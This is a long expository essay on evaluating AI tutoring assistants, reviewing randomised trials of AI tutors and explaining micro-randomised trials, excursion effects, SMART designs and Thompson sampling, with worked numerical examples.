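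A better test is to randomise how people use the same assistant. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tried this in an econometrics course in Chile, with an assistant built on the course materials. Before the midterm exam, a random third of the students got emails encouraging them to use it. Usage rose by 11 percentage points, but midterm grades barely changed (+0.05 standard deviations, standard error 0.12). Before the final exam, a new random half got emails on how to use it as a tutor, with prompts for step-by-step reasoning, practice questions and feedback. Their final grades were 0.22 standard deviations higher (standard error 0.10), and their pass rate was 12.8 percentage points higher. The gain came on questions that required a written answer, with no detectable effect on multiple-choice questions.

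The two trials don't quite establish Gallegos's conclusion that guidance matters more than adoption. The difference between the two effects is about 0.17 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.15, so it could be due to chance. The emails about guidance also raised the share of students who used the assistant by another 11 percentage points, and the advice to do practice questions might have helped students who never opened it. But the second trial does provide randomised evidence that telling people how to study with an assistant can improve their results on an unaided exam.

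### Assistants that ask against assistants that answer

Few trials directly compare assistants that ask questions with assistants that answer them, and the results give little support to the idea that asking is better. In one trial, known as "Socrates went Nuclear" (*Comparing Interaction Strategies for AI systems in a Learning Context*), Clin Deffarges, Kosmyna and Maes had fifty people learn about nuclear safety procedures from a video. The participants then worked with an unrestricted chatbot, a "Socratic" chatbot that gave hints but no final answers, or a system without conversation that adjusted the difficulty of its questions to their brain signals. On a test straight afterwards, the unrestricted chatbot group had gained over 0.8 standard deviations more than either of the other groups.

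Most users of the unrestricted chatbot simply asked it for answers. The Socratic group at first tried to reason through the hints, then gradually disengaged. Clin Deffarges and colleagues think the unrestricted chatbot's users may have done better only because the test came immediately and mostly covered facts. This explanation is reasonable because early advantages often disappear in research on human learning, but without a later test it is a guess. The size of the effect is also doubtful. A trial with about seventeen people per group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.97 standard deviations. Significant results from trials this small usually overstate the true effect.

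In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, Blasco and Charisi tested a Socratic chatbot against an ordinary one among 122 pupils aged 14 to 18. Pupils engaged and interacted more with the Socratic version, but it did not significantly improve learning, and more pupils found it unhelpful. Overall, pupils struggled to apply what they had learned to new situations once the AI was gone. If the groups were equal in size, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller but still useful benefit from Socratic questioning.

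A benefit may also take time to appear. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) found larger learning gains with a Socratic programming tutor, but only in the third session. Students nevertheless rated it less efficient than a tutor that made them improve their prompts.

The largest trial, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle school pupils in Tennessee to one of two versions of a maths practice program. When a pupil made a mistake, the ordinary version showed the worked solution. The AI version led the pupil through the problem step by step, sometimes offering a two-choice question as a hint. The researchers also required a randomly chosen half of the pupils to get three answers in a row right before moving on. They expected this rule to give pupils a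 reason to use the tutor properly, since someone who only copied an answer would get stuck on the next problem.

A week later, everyone took a four-question test. Two questions covered the topic the pupil had practised, and two covered a topic that the program had randomly given to other pupils. Under the three-in-a-row rule, pupils with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher than pupils without it on the question matching their first exercise. They did no better on the equivalent question from the unpractised topic, as expected if the benefit came from better practice. But the 3-point gain was only marginally significant, and without the rule the AI made almost no difference. The rule alone led pupils to practise more and made them much more likely to reach three in a row, but it didn't improve their later test scores.

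In the earlier trial in Turkey, the guarded tutor did not improve exam results compared with having no AI. Oreopoulos and colleagues, who include one of that trial's researchers, suggest that students may have lost interest when they realised the tutor wouldn't give them answers. If so, an assistant that asks the letter-writer for reasons may fail because she stops trying to answer, even if answering would have helped her. A company that deploys such an assistant has to count this loss of interest as part of the assistant's effect.

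### When the outcome is work made with the tool

In some trials, people who are given the assistant keep it throughout. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by researchers from Bocconi University and OpenAI with 1,053 first-year students. The researchers randomly assigned classes to a short training game in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT with GPT-4o, both or neither. The training taught students to explain why a cause would have its effect and to say when it would not. Students then spent 45 minutes on a real business problem, how to get more alumni to know about and use the university's merchandise shop, and wrote recommendations of up to 180 words.

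ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from an estimated 2.09 in the group with neither ChatGPT nor the training. It also made students' recommendations more logically coherent and more similar to those of three experts. The training did not raise grades, but among students without ChatGPT it increased the use of explanations of why something would work (by about 0.55 standard deviations) and statements of when it would not (by about 0.85).

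The interpretation of these results depends on whether ChatGPT could have written the text. Students without ChatGPT presumably wrote their own recommendations, so comparing those who had the training with those who didn't gives some evidence of how they reasoned, at least for the next 45 minutes. The texts of students with ChatGPT are as ambiguous as the first essays at Middlebury. This is also true of students who had both ChatGPT and the training, whose texts contained even more explanations of why things would work. The researchers take this as a sign that students kept using the trained skill, but acknowledge that the trial did not trace how they thought. A student could also have pasted the ideas from the training into a prompt.

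OpenAI says in its short account of the trial, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), that students weren't simply handing the assignment over to ChatGPT, since they had to decide what to ask and what to submit. But that would also be true of a student who only chose between two paragraphs that ChatGPT wrote. Giving the students a second business problem a week later, without ChatGPT, would have shown whether they had learned anything from using it. Without that test, the trial shows what novices produce with GPT-4o, which is useful to an employer, but not whether they became better at solving such problems.

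### Missing people, short follow-ups and small samples

Even a trial that tests people without the assistant can give misleading results if some of them drop out. Suppose 100 letter-writers get an assistant that asks for reasons and 100 get one that drafts letters. A week later, 70 of the first group return and score an average of 13.5 out of 20, while 90 of the second return and average 12.5. Being asked for reasons seems to raise scores by a point. But if twenty more people from the first group had returned and averaged 9, that group's average would also have been 12.5.

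Researchers can reduce this risk by testing people where they already have to be. Gallegos used course exams, but the analysis still covered only 75 to 80 per cent of the students who had enrolled. At Middlebury, nearly everyone came back for the second session, and the return rate was similar for students with and without AI. When many people are missing, researchers should at least report how many left each group and how badly the missing people would have had to score to erase the result.

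Follow-up is also short. Two trials (Liu and colleagues; Clin Deffarges and colleagues) tested people immediately, and two (Contractor and Reyes; Oreopoulos and colleagues) tested them after a week. Contractor and Reyes knew of only two other AI trials that had measured retention, one after a day and the other after a week. Testing after a week can show that a gain doesn't disappear right away, but not what happens to someone who uses an assistant every day for a year, which is the situation people worry about most.

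Most of these trials are too small to detect effects of a realistic size. In the second trial by Liu and colleagues, the estimated increase in skipping was 0.10 standard deviations, but the data were compatible with anything from a small decrease to an increase of 0.26. This result is weak evidence either way about whether AI reduces persistence.

A trial can also be less precise than its number of participants suggests. The Bocconi trial randomised 13 whole classes of about 81 students each. Students in one class share a teacher and a room, so their results tend to be alike. If m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ were 0.05, this factor would be 1 + 80 × 0.05 = 5, and the 1,053 students would provide about as much information as 211 assigned individually. The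 lost precision hardly matters for ChatGPT's effect on grades, which is large, but it matters more for the finding that training had no effect on grades.

The Tennessee trial assigned thousands of pupils individually, but its short lesson limited how much they could learn. Among pupils with neither the AI nor the three-in-a-row rule, practising a topic raised later scores by about 5 percentage points per question. A tutor that made practice 50% more effective would therefore add less than 3 points, which is hard to detect on a test with two relevant questions, even with 6,000 pupils.

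### Why these trials can't identify the turn that mattered

These trials randomise people only once, so they measure the effect of an assistant's whole policy. The Tennessee tutor, for example, offered hints before the first attempt, walked pupils through their mistakes and explained individual steps, and the trial measured the combined effect of this help on the later test.

Oreopoulos and colleagues examined what happened after each mistake. Pupils with the AI were more likely to get their next attempt right, but random assignment doesn't fully protect this comparison. Pupils with the AI made fewer mistakes, so their mistakes may have been on harder problems or come from weaker pupils than those in the other group. The comparison also doesn't show how a particular walkthrough affected performance on the test a week later. To measure that, the program would have to choose at random, after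 each mistake, whether to walk the pupil through the problem or show the worked solution.

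## Trials that randomise single interventions within a person's use

For about a decade, health researchers have used phone apps to run *micro-randomised trials*, which randomise whether the same person receives an intervention at each of many moments.

Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015) developed the design in *Microrandomized trials* for apps that try to give people the right support at the right time and place. A micro-randomised trial helps designers decide which parts of an app to keep and when to use them, whereas an ordinary trial tests whether the finished app works. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* reports that more than 80 published studies had discussed or used the design by late 2025.

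### How such a trial runs

HeartSteps is an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) reanalysed a six-week trial of it with 37 people. The app could send a suggestion to walk or stretch at five *decision points* a day, or 210 per person over the trial. At each one, it first checked whether the person was *eligible*, meaning not driving, not already walking, and connected to the internet. People were eligible at about 80 per cent of decision points, and at those the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6, called the *propensity*. Because the researchers set the propensity, they don't have to work out afterwards why one moment got a suggestion and another did not. The proximal outcome was the number of steps the person took in the next half hour.

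Each message the letter-writer sends would be a decision point. The turn might be eligible if her message makes a claim that she could defend, and ineligible if she has just refused to answer a question. The program has to determine eligibility from the history before it randomly chooses between asking and answering. Otherwise that choice could influence which turns enter the analysis.

### The excursion effect

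Let Qₜ be the quality of the woman's next message after turn t, and let Iₜ equal 1 if turn t is eligible. As before, A = 1 means that the assistant asks for reasons and A = 0 means that it answers. The *excursion effect* at turn t is

E[Qₜ(1) − Qₜ(0) | Iₜ = 1].

The assistant follows the trial's policy, including its coin flips, until turn t, when it departs from the policy to either ask or answer. The excursion effect is the average difference in outcome between asking and answering, taken over all the histories that the policy produces at eligible turns. Researchers can also estimate the effect separately for different kinds of turn, such as those where the user has or hasn't given a reason.

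Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016) defined this kind of effect and showed how to estimate it in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*. The effect's value depends on how often the trial intervened, which they acknowledge is unusual in causal inference, so they advise researchers always to report the trial's probabilities of intervening alongside the estimate. Lin and Qian (2026) explain in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* that a positive effect means the proximal outcome would improve if the assistant intervened more often at such moments than it did under the trial's policy. The effect does not compare an assistant that always asks with one that never does.

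The outcome can also be measured several decision points after the intervention. Boruvka and colleagues illustrate this with data from 28 students who used a phone app meant to reduce smoking and heavy drinking. They estimated that a mindfulness message changed smoking two reports later by −0.49 cigarettes a day, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.74 to 0.76. The app chose its messages by a rule, not at random, so the example demonstrates the method but is not evidence about mindfulness.

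### Weighted and centred least squares

The standard way to estimate an excursion effect is a regression with two adjustments. It chooses the effect β, together with a prediction g(Hₜ) of the next message's quality from the history, to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ Iₜ Wₜ [Qₜ − g(Hₜ) − (Aₜ − p̃)β]².

The sum runs over all people and turns. If the assistant asks with the same probability at every eligible turn, p̃ is that probability and every weight Wₜ is 1. Subtracting p̃ from Aₜ is called *centring*. With a fair coin, it recodes asking as +½ and answering as −½. The recoded variable averages zero whatever the history, so it is uncorrelated with anything earlier. A poor prediction g(Hₜ) therefore makes the estimate of β noisier without biasing it. This is useful for conversations because nobody has a good model for predicting the next message from a whole transcript.

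The weights matter when the propensity varies. Suppose again that a question adds 3 points only if the user has already given a reason, but that the points now measure the quality of the next message. If the user has given a reason at half of the eligible turns, the average effect is 1.5 points. Suppose also that the assistant asks a question at 50 per cent of the turns with a reason and 10 per cent of the others. An ordinary regression that adjusts for whether the user gave a reason would estimate the effect at about 2.2 points, because it relies most on the turns with a reason, where questions and answers were evenly balanced.

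To correct this, the analyst weights each turn by Wₜ, the overall probability of the chosen action divided by its probability given the history. The assistant asks at 30 per cent of turns overall. At turns with a reason, each question gets a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and each answer 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. At the other turns, each question gets 0.3/0.1 = 3 and each answer 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. Every hundred turns of either kind then count as 30 questions and 70 answers, and the estimate returns to 1.5.

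Boruvka and colleagues checked the method on 1,000 simulated trials, each with 30 people and 30 decision points, where the true effect was −0.20. When the probability of treatment depended on a variable that also strongly changed the effect, their method gave −0.20 on average and a standard regression gave −0.10. Another simulation assigned treatment with a probability of 50% every time, but a common adjustment for the correlation between a person's successive measurements still moved the average estimate to −0.13. Analysts of such trials therefore can't use the usual regression for repeated measurements without modifying it.

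### Effects on a later test

The quality of the next message is only a step towards the woman's test score Y a week later. Qian defines a *distal excursion effect* for outcomes like Y:

τ(t) = E[Y(π, Aₜ = 1) − Y(π, Aₜ = 0)].

Here the assistant follows the trial's policy π at every turn before and after t. At turn t, it asks a question in one case and answers in the other, but if the turn is ineligible, it answers in both. The effect includes all later changes in the conversation that the question causes, such as a better second message that leads to a better third reply.

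Nobody takes the test under both versions, so Qian identifies the effect by reweighting the people in the trial. If pₜ is the probability of asking given the history, then

τ(t) = E[Iₜ (Aₜ/pₜ − (1 − Aₜ)/(1 − pₜ)) Y].

The analysis weights each person's score by 1/pₜ if they got a question at turn t and by 1/(1 − pₜ) if they got an answer, where pₜ is the probability of getting a question at that turn. A person who had a one-in-five chance of getting a question and got one therefore counts as five people.

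The earlier example of careful and hurried users shows why this works. The assistant asked a question of 80 per cent of the careful users and 20 per cent of the hurried ones, and the raw gap in scores was 4.6 points although the true effect was 1. Suppose the assistant had made each choice at random, with probabilities that depended only on the user's text, and had saved those probabilities. Among people who got the question, the 40 careful ones (score 16) count 1.25 times each and the 10 hurried ones (score 10) count 5 times each, for an average of 13. The same calculation for people who got an answer gives 12, so the estimated effect is 1, the true value.

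The method depends on three assumptions. First, one person's treatment must not affect another's score, which could fail if classmates discuss what the assistant asked them. Second, each option must have some chance of being chosen at every eligible turn. Third, among people with the same history, the choice must be unrelated to how they would have scored under either option. Random assignment guarantees the second and third assumptions but not the first.

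Older methods would model the score under every possible sequence of questions and answers. Qian's effect measures the result of changing one turn while the others follow the trial's policy, so ten turns require estimating only ten numbers, or fewer if the effect changes smoothly from turn to turn. In simulations, Qian's estimator had almost no bias with as few as 30 people, even when the model of the outcome was deliberately wrong. Its confidence intervals contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time.

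### Why a question's value depends on the other questions

Qian uses a simple model to show how an intervention can wear people out. Suppose an assistant can ask a woman a question at each of two turns in a conversation. Each question adds 2 points to her later score, but being asked twice annoys her and lowers her score by 1 point, so two questions add 3 points in total. In a trial where the assistant asks at the second turn half the time, the first question adds an average of 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 points. In a trial where it asks at the second turn 90% of the time, the first question adds an average of 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 points. The woman, the question and the test are the same in both trials, so the effect is smaller in the second only because the assistant asks more often at the second turn.

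A larger penalty for asking twice can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose either question alone adds 2 points, but asking both subtracts 3, so the two together add only 1. The first question's estimated effect is then 0.5 points if the second follows half the time, and −0.7 points if it follows nine times in ten. If the assistant also asks nine times in ten at the first turn, the second question's estimated effect is −0.7 points too. A developer who dropped both questions on this evidence would miss the 2 points that asking just one would have added.

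An excursion effect therefore depends on the policy in use when it was estimated. It can guide one small change to that policy, but the developer then has to estimate the effects again. Two trials of the same question can also disagree without either being wrong, if their policies differ. Researchers who plan to deploy an assistant that asks at a fifth of turns should probably run the trial near that rate. For the same precision, they would need about 1.6 times as many turns as a trial that asks at half of turns, by the usual formula 1/(4p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of asking.

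### Early prompts in HeartSteps

Qian applied the distal effect to HeartSteps to estimate how a suggestion in the first five weeks changed a person's average daily steps in week 6. Averaged over the five weeks, sending one suggestion raised the later average by an estimated 69 steps a day (95 per cent confidence interval −107 to 245). When Qian let the effect change linearly over time, the estimate was 344 steps a day at the first decision point (−74 to 761) and fell by 3.4 steps with each further decision point (−7.5 to 0.7), reaching zero after about three weeks. With a more flexible curve, the estimated effect rose during the first week, peaked at the end of that week and fell to zero around the end of the second.

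Earlier prompts thus had larger estimated long-term effects, even though they were further from the measurement. Qian suggests that early prompts may help people start a habit, while later ones reach people who already have the habit or have stopped paying attention. Both explanations would also apply to an assistant that asks for reasons. A user might learn in the first few conversations to expect the question and ask it herself, or she might learn to ignore it.

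The evidence for this pattern is weak, since all three intervals include zero. The average effect of 69 steps is also hard to believe. Five weeks contain 175 decision points, so if the effects of separate prompts were additive, sending all of them would raise daily steps by about 12,000 compared with sending none. Either most of the 69 steps is noise or the effects are not additive.

The app also kept sending suggestions in week 6, so that week's step count is not an unassisted test of whether people had formed a habit. Qian notes that the effects might have been different if the suggestions had stopped after week 5.

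### When an intervention makes people leave

An assistant that asks for reasons may annoy some people into closing the chat. Suppose 30 per cent of the people who get a question at the first turn of the two-turn conversation leave, while everyone who gets an answer stays. The assistant asks half of those still present a question at the second turn, and asking the same person twice subtracts 1 point. People who get a question first gain 2 points from it, and 35 per cent of them gain a net 1 point from a second question, for an average of 2.35. People who get an answer first gain an average of 1 point from the second turn. The first question therefore adds 1.35 points, instead of the 1.5 it would add if everyone stayed, because some people leave before the assistant can ask them again.

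Qian's distal effect includes this loss by treating a turn that never happens as ineligible. It averages over everyone, including people who never reach a given turn. If 40 per cent of users reach turn four and a question there adds 2 points to their scores, the distal effect at turn four is 0.8 points. The proximal excursion effect covers only eligible turns, so it leaves out these later consequences. An intervention could improve the next message every time the assistant uses it and still do harm overall by driving people away.

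Departures can also bias the estimate of the proximal effect, because a person who leaves doesn't write a next message. Suppose careful users always write messages of quality 8 and hurried users messages of quality 4, whatever the assistant does, and the two groups are equally large. When the assistant answers, everyone replies and the average is 6. When it asks a question instead, half of the hurried users leave, and the average among those who reply is 6.7. The question appears to improve people's messages, but the average rose only because some hurried users left.

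Phone trials have the same problem on a large scale. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes a stop-smoking study in which 99 participants could get up to six prompts a day. The app asked them to report the proximal outcome an hour after each randomisation, and 35 per cent of these reports were missing. Reports were missing most often at the end of the day, and heavier smokers skipped fewer. If stressed people tend both to ignore the advice and to skip the report, the remaining data make the prompts look better than they are. Researchers can check whether missing reports are related to age, time of day or other recorded facts, but these checks cannot rule out that people skipped the report because the prompt had failed.

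One remedy is to make the proximal outcome whether the woman sends another message that contains a reason, and to count leaving as a no, so that no data are missing. But people also leave because they have what they came for. Someone who gets her finished letter and closes the chat would count as a failure, so the measure would be biased towards asking. A better remedy is to give the later test to everyone the trial randomised, including people who left after one turn. Leaving is then one way the question can affect the score, and the only missing data are from people who don't take the test.

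### A trial with psychotherapy students

In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) applied this design to people learning with a language model. For five weeks, 25 doctoral students in a psychotherapy course held spoken practice sessions with simulated patients. After each session, the system randomly assigned one of four review activities with equal probability. The activities varied in whether the student got feedback from a language model and whether the student reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said (*utterances*).

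Students reflected on the whole session by answering two questions, about what had been hard and what they would change. In utterance-level reflection, they worked through selected replies in three steps. With feedback, they compared their reply with an alternative from the model, considered how the patient would have responded to it, and wrote a new version. Without feedback, they explained what they had intended, considered how the reply had affected the patient, and decided whether to change it.

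The students completed 171 sessions, with a median of seven randomisations each, and rated what they had learned after 91 of them. The rating averaged two seven-point items, on whether the practice was valuable and whether it gave useful insights. Language classifiers scored each student's skills in the next practice session. The table gives differences from whole-session reflection without feedback, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

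| Review activity | Perceived learning | Strong questions in next session | Suggestions needing improvement in next session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session, no feedback | 4.61 (reference) | reference | reference |
| Utterances, no feedback | −0.55 (−2.18 to 1.08) | −0.001 (−0.13 to 0.13) | +0.013 (−0.00 to 0.03) |
| Whole session, AI feedback | +0.05 (−0.91 to 1.02) | −0.075 (−0.25 to 0.10) | +0.017 (0.00 to 0.03) |
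| Utterances, AI feedback | +1.29 (0.29 to 2.29) | −0.129 (−0.25 to −0.01) | +0.014 (−0.01 to 0.03) |

Students asked significantly fewer strong questions in the session after the activity they rated highest. Louie and colleagues suggest that students were thinking critically about the feedback and trying other techniques, which the classifiers did not measure. This is possible, since the course had moved on from basic listening skills to the relationship between therapist and patient. But nobody tested this explanation, and the students might equally have learned to ask worse questions.

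Both results are less certain than the paper's markers of statistical significance suggest. Ratings are missing for 80 of the 171 sessions, and the paper doesn't break these down by activity. If half the sessions with the best-rated activity went unrated, and those students would have given it 3.3 on average, its true mean would be 4.61, the same as the reference. Students may well skip the rating after an activity that bores them. They skipped most of the written reflections, completing them in only 16 of 88 sessions with utterance-level reflection and 1 of 48 with whole-session reflection.

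A software fault also hid the questions in 48 per cent of the sessions assigned to whole-session reflection. The main analysis leaves these sessions out, which removes sessions from only two of the four activities and could upset the balance from randomisation. When Louie and colleagues included them, the advantage in ratings was 1.00 point (0.32 to 1.67). This is the safer estimate, and it suggests that the fault did not produce the result. The conference abstract's claim that the activity outperformed all the others is too strong, because Louie and colleagues tested each activity only against the reference.

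The main worry about the skill results is the number of comparisons. Louie and colleagues compared three activities with the reference on four skills and report no correction for multiple comparisons. Even if no activity had any effect, twelve independent comparisons would have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. The study found two: the fall in strong questions and a slight rise in suggestions that needed improvement after feedback with whole-session reflection. The best-rated activity changed each of the other two skills, empathy and reflecting the patient's words back, by −0.095 (−0.24 to 0.05). These two skills have identical estimates and intervals for every activity, so one set is almost certainly a copying error.

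The measurements are noisy as well. The classifier for strong questions agreed with human labels 78 per cent of the time. At most 146 sessions were followed by another within the trial, and the next patient usually brought a different problem. The drop in strong questions is a reason to measure skills directly in a larger trial, but it does not establish that the activity did harm. The final survey of students' confidence as counsellors could have measured longer-term change, but it came during exam week and no more than ten students filled it in.

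The trial shows that a class of 25 can be enough for a randomised comparison of four activities, at least if the effects are large. Randomising feedback and reflection separately was also useful, because neither seemed to raise ratings alone. A study of AI feedback with only whole-session reflection would therefore have found no effect.

### Randomising turns inside one chat

Louie and colleagues randomised what happened after a conversation rather than what the assistant did during it. Randomising within a chat changes the design in several ways. First, the decision points are closer together. HeartSteps spaced them hours apart, so each half hour of step counting ended before the next decision point. In a chat, the next one comes when the user replies.

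Earlier questions stay in the transcript and in her mind, but this *carry-over* does not by itself bias the estimate, because the coin flip at turn t does not depend on what came before. The study does, however, estimate the effect of a question asked among other questions. The problem is harder when the outcome is measured later, such as the quality of her fourth message after the question, because the assistant has by then flipped the coin three more times. Lin and Qian define the effect in such cases as the effect of one intervention followed by none, so with a fair coin only one conversation in eight fits the definition. Boruvka and colleagues let the later turns follow the trial's policy, which uses all the data but counts any follow-up questions as part of the effect. Their version seems better suited to an assistant, since it would be odd to test a question that the assistant never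 follows up.

Chats also offer few decision points. A conversation might have five eligible turns, compared with 210 decision points in HeartSteps. Suppose each question raises the later test score by 0.10 standard deviations, the effects add up, and everyone has five eligible turns. By the formula used earlier, a trial that flips a fair coin at every turn needs about 628 people to detect the average effect of a question. A trial that assigns each person once, to either five questions or none, needs only about 126, because it compares the most questions a person can get with the fewest. Detecting the effect of a question at one particular turn, such as turn three, takes about 3,140. Researchers can recruit fewer people if they follow the same people over many chats, as Louie and colleagues did with practice sessions.

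The assistant's behaviour affects how many turns a chat has, since many chats end when it finishes a letter and last longer when it asks a question. Talkative users also contribute more turns, so an average over all turns gives them more weight than an average over users does. Researchers should say which average they report.

The treatment is the most awkward part of this design to adapt to an assistant. HeartSteps sent short suggestions to walk or stretch, but an assistant writes a new message for every history, so "ask for reasons" covers thousands of different texts, some of them bad questions. The researcher knows the probability that a turn was assigned to asking, but not the probability of the exact words. The trial therefore estimates the effect of instructing this particular model to ask. If the model sometimes doesn't follow the instruction and drafts the letter anyway, the analyst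 should still count that turn as asking. Reclassifying turns by what the model wrote would bring back confounding, because a model may fail to follow the instruction more often with users who write impatiently.

At every eligible turn, the model can write and save both a question and a draft, and a coin flip can determine which one the woman sees. Human coders can then check, without knowing which message she saw, whether the questions were real questions and how the two texts differed in length and tone. The model has to write twice as much text, and separating the effect of the question from the effect of not receiving the letter still requires a third option, the draft with a question attached. Lin and Qian's method handles several options at once, and they mention a trial of an app for reducing cannabis use that randomised among seven. But each added option leaves fewer turns for the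 others. With four equally likely options, the psychotherapy course's 171 sessions gave about 43 per option.

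## Trials that adapt as results arrive

The trials described so far assigned treatments with probabilities fixed in advance, regardless of how people responded. In an *adaptive trial*, treatment depends on earlier responses. The two main designs answer different questions. A *sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial*, or SMART, randomises a person again based on their own earlier response, using fixed probabilities. A *response-adaptive trial* changes the probabilities so that later people more often get whatever seemed to work for earlier people.

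### Testing a rule such as "ask first, explain if she is stuck"

An assistant could ask a person for reasons first and explain only if the person is stuck, as a sensible teacher would. Statisticians call this kind of rule a *dynamic treatment regime*, and a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART) can test it as a whole.

Suppose a trial has 400 people like the letter-writer. The assistant asks 200 of them, chosen at random, for reasons. If someone's next message contains no reason, she counts as stuck and is randomized again, with equal chances of getting an explanation or another question. The other 200 just get answers, and they average 12.8 on the test a week later.

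| People asked for reasons | Number | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a reason | 120 | 14 |
| Stuck, then got an explanation | 40 | 12 |
| Stuck, then got another question | 40 | 9 |

The 200 people asked first average 12.6, so a trial that compared only the first move would favour answering. But the rule "ask first, explain if stuck" does better than either first move. The 160 people whose treatment fits this rule average 13.5, which is too high because half of the stuck people got the other option and are missing from this average. Counting each stuck person among the 160 twice corrects this and gives 13.2. The rule "ask first, then ask again" scores 12.0.

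Many SMARTs test more rules at once. The design in *A joint longitudinal-survival framework for dynamic treatment regimen evaluation* (2026) randomises non-responders in both first-stage groups, so it contains four rules. ADAPT-R, a trial of ways to keep HIV patients in care, contained 15, according to *Cost Effectiveness Analyses for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2025). ADAPT-R also randomised patients who were doing well on an active intervention to continue or stop it. This step would also be useful in a trial of an assistant, because withdrawing the questions from some of the people who answer them well would show whether they still give reasons unprompted.

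Most SMARTs stop at two stages because the number of treatment sequences grows quickly and leaves few people in each, as *Simulation-based Power Analysis for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2026) explains. SMARTs also usually take longer than single-stage trials, according to *Interim Analysis in Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials for Survival Outcomes* (2025). The extra time matters less in a chat, where the stages may be a minute apart and most of the wait is for the later test. Researchers who also want to estimate the excursion effects of single messages can add micro-randomisation within each stage, as *Evaluating time-varying treatment effects in hybrid SMART-MRT designs* (2026) describes.

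### Thompson sampling

Response-adaptive trials usually assign treatment with a *bandit algorithm*, named after the gambler who must work out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Each option is an *arm*, and the result the algorithm is designed to increase is the *reward*. *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm* (Williams, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) describes the use of Thompson sampling, a common bandit algorithm, in three university courses. The arms were different explanations, hints or tips that students saw after attempting a homework problem.

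Suppose the reward is 1 if the person's next message contains a reason and 0 if not. At the start, the algorithm treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each arm (asking and answering), which is a Beta(1, 1) distribution. A success adds 1 to the first number in that arm's distribution, and a failure adds 1 to the second. For each new person, the algorithm draws one success rate at random from each arm's distribution and uses the arm with the higher draw. An arm's chance of selection therefore equals the probability, given the data so far, that it has the higher success rate.

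If the first person gets a question and gives a reason, the distribution for asking becomes Beta(2, 1), and the chance that the next person gets a question rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the second person gets an answer and gives no reason, the distribution for answering becomes Beta(1, 2), and the chance of a question rises to 5/6 after only two people.

### Learning from the wrong result

Thompson sampling needs a reward soon after each choice. If an assistant starts one conversation a minute and the test for each comes a week later, it will have made 10,080 choices before the first score arrives. The designer will be tempted to use a faster measure as the reward.

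Suppose users rate each reply from 1 to 5. Answers average 4.4 and questions average 3.8, with a standard deviation of 1. A week later, people who got a question average 16 out of 20 on the unassisted test and people who got an answer average 12, with a standard deviation of 4. The trial assigns the first 40 people by coin flip and the rest by Thompson sampling, with the ratings as the reward.

If the first 40 ratings match the true averages, answering leads by 0.6, or 1.9 standard errors. The chance of being asked a question drops to about 3 per cent, then falls towards 0.4 per cent as ratings of answers accumulate. Only about five of the next 960 people get a question. The 1,000 people average 12.1 on the test. A coin flip throughout would have given an average of 14, and asking everyone a question would have given 16. The algorithm still appears to be working well, because average ratings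 rise.

The algorithm has also left the better arm with little data. With 25 people in one arm and 975 in the other, the trial estimates the difference in test scores about as precisely as a balanced trial of 98 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.6 points either side of the estimate, compared with 0.5 points if the 1,000 had been split evenly. A significance test would still detect a 4-point effect but would probably miss a 1-point effect. And 20 of the 25 people who got questions were among the first 40 to arrive, so if early users are keener than later ones, the comparison is also confounded.

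Quick and slow results conflict more in some cases than in others. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) compared hints, paragraphs from the lesson, definitions and no help in a free online tutoring system run by CK-12, an American non-profit. Whenever a student got a question wrong, the system chose one of these options at random. The researchers recorded whether the second attempt was right and estimated the student's ability from first attempts throughout the practice session. The table shows their estimates for 178 biology questions where the type of help seemed to affect ability.

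| How the system chooses help | Second attempts correct | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| Best for the second attempt | 67.2% | 0.250 |
| Best for ability | 60.6% | 0.332 |

Choosing help by its effect on the second attempt captured a little over half of the possible gain in ability, which was much better than choosing at random. The difference between 0.250 and 0.332 is uncertain, since each figure has a margin of error of about 0.11. It is probably also exaggerated, because the researchers picked these questions using the same data. Across all 1,336 biology questions, the two policies gave almost the same ability (0.101 and 0.105). The ability measure comes from the same practice session, so it is weak evidence of what students could do a week later.

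Ability, the slower measure, was much noisier. Based on the variances and average gaps that Schmucker and colleagues report, finding which type of help is best for ability takes roughly nine or ten times as many students as finding which is best for the second attempt. A designer who waits for the outcome that matters therefore needs more time and more students.

### Using early results without being ruled by them

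A trial can reduce the delay by predicting the later outcome from early results and correcting the prediction as more data come in. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify used this approach to recommend podcasts that listeners would return to over 60 days. The model learned from old podcasts how the first days of listening relate to the full 60. For a new podcast, it predicts the 60-day result from the listening so far, with a margin of uncertainty, and Thompson sampling draws from that prediction to choose what to recommend. In a large randomised test, this did significantly better than a recommender without the early signals, and Spotify now uses it.

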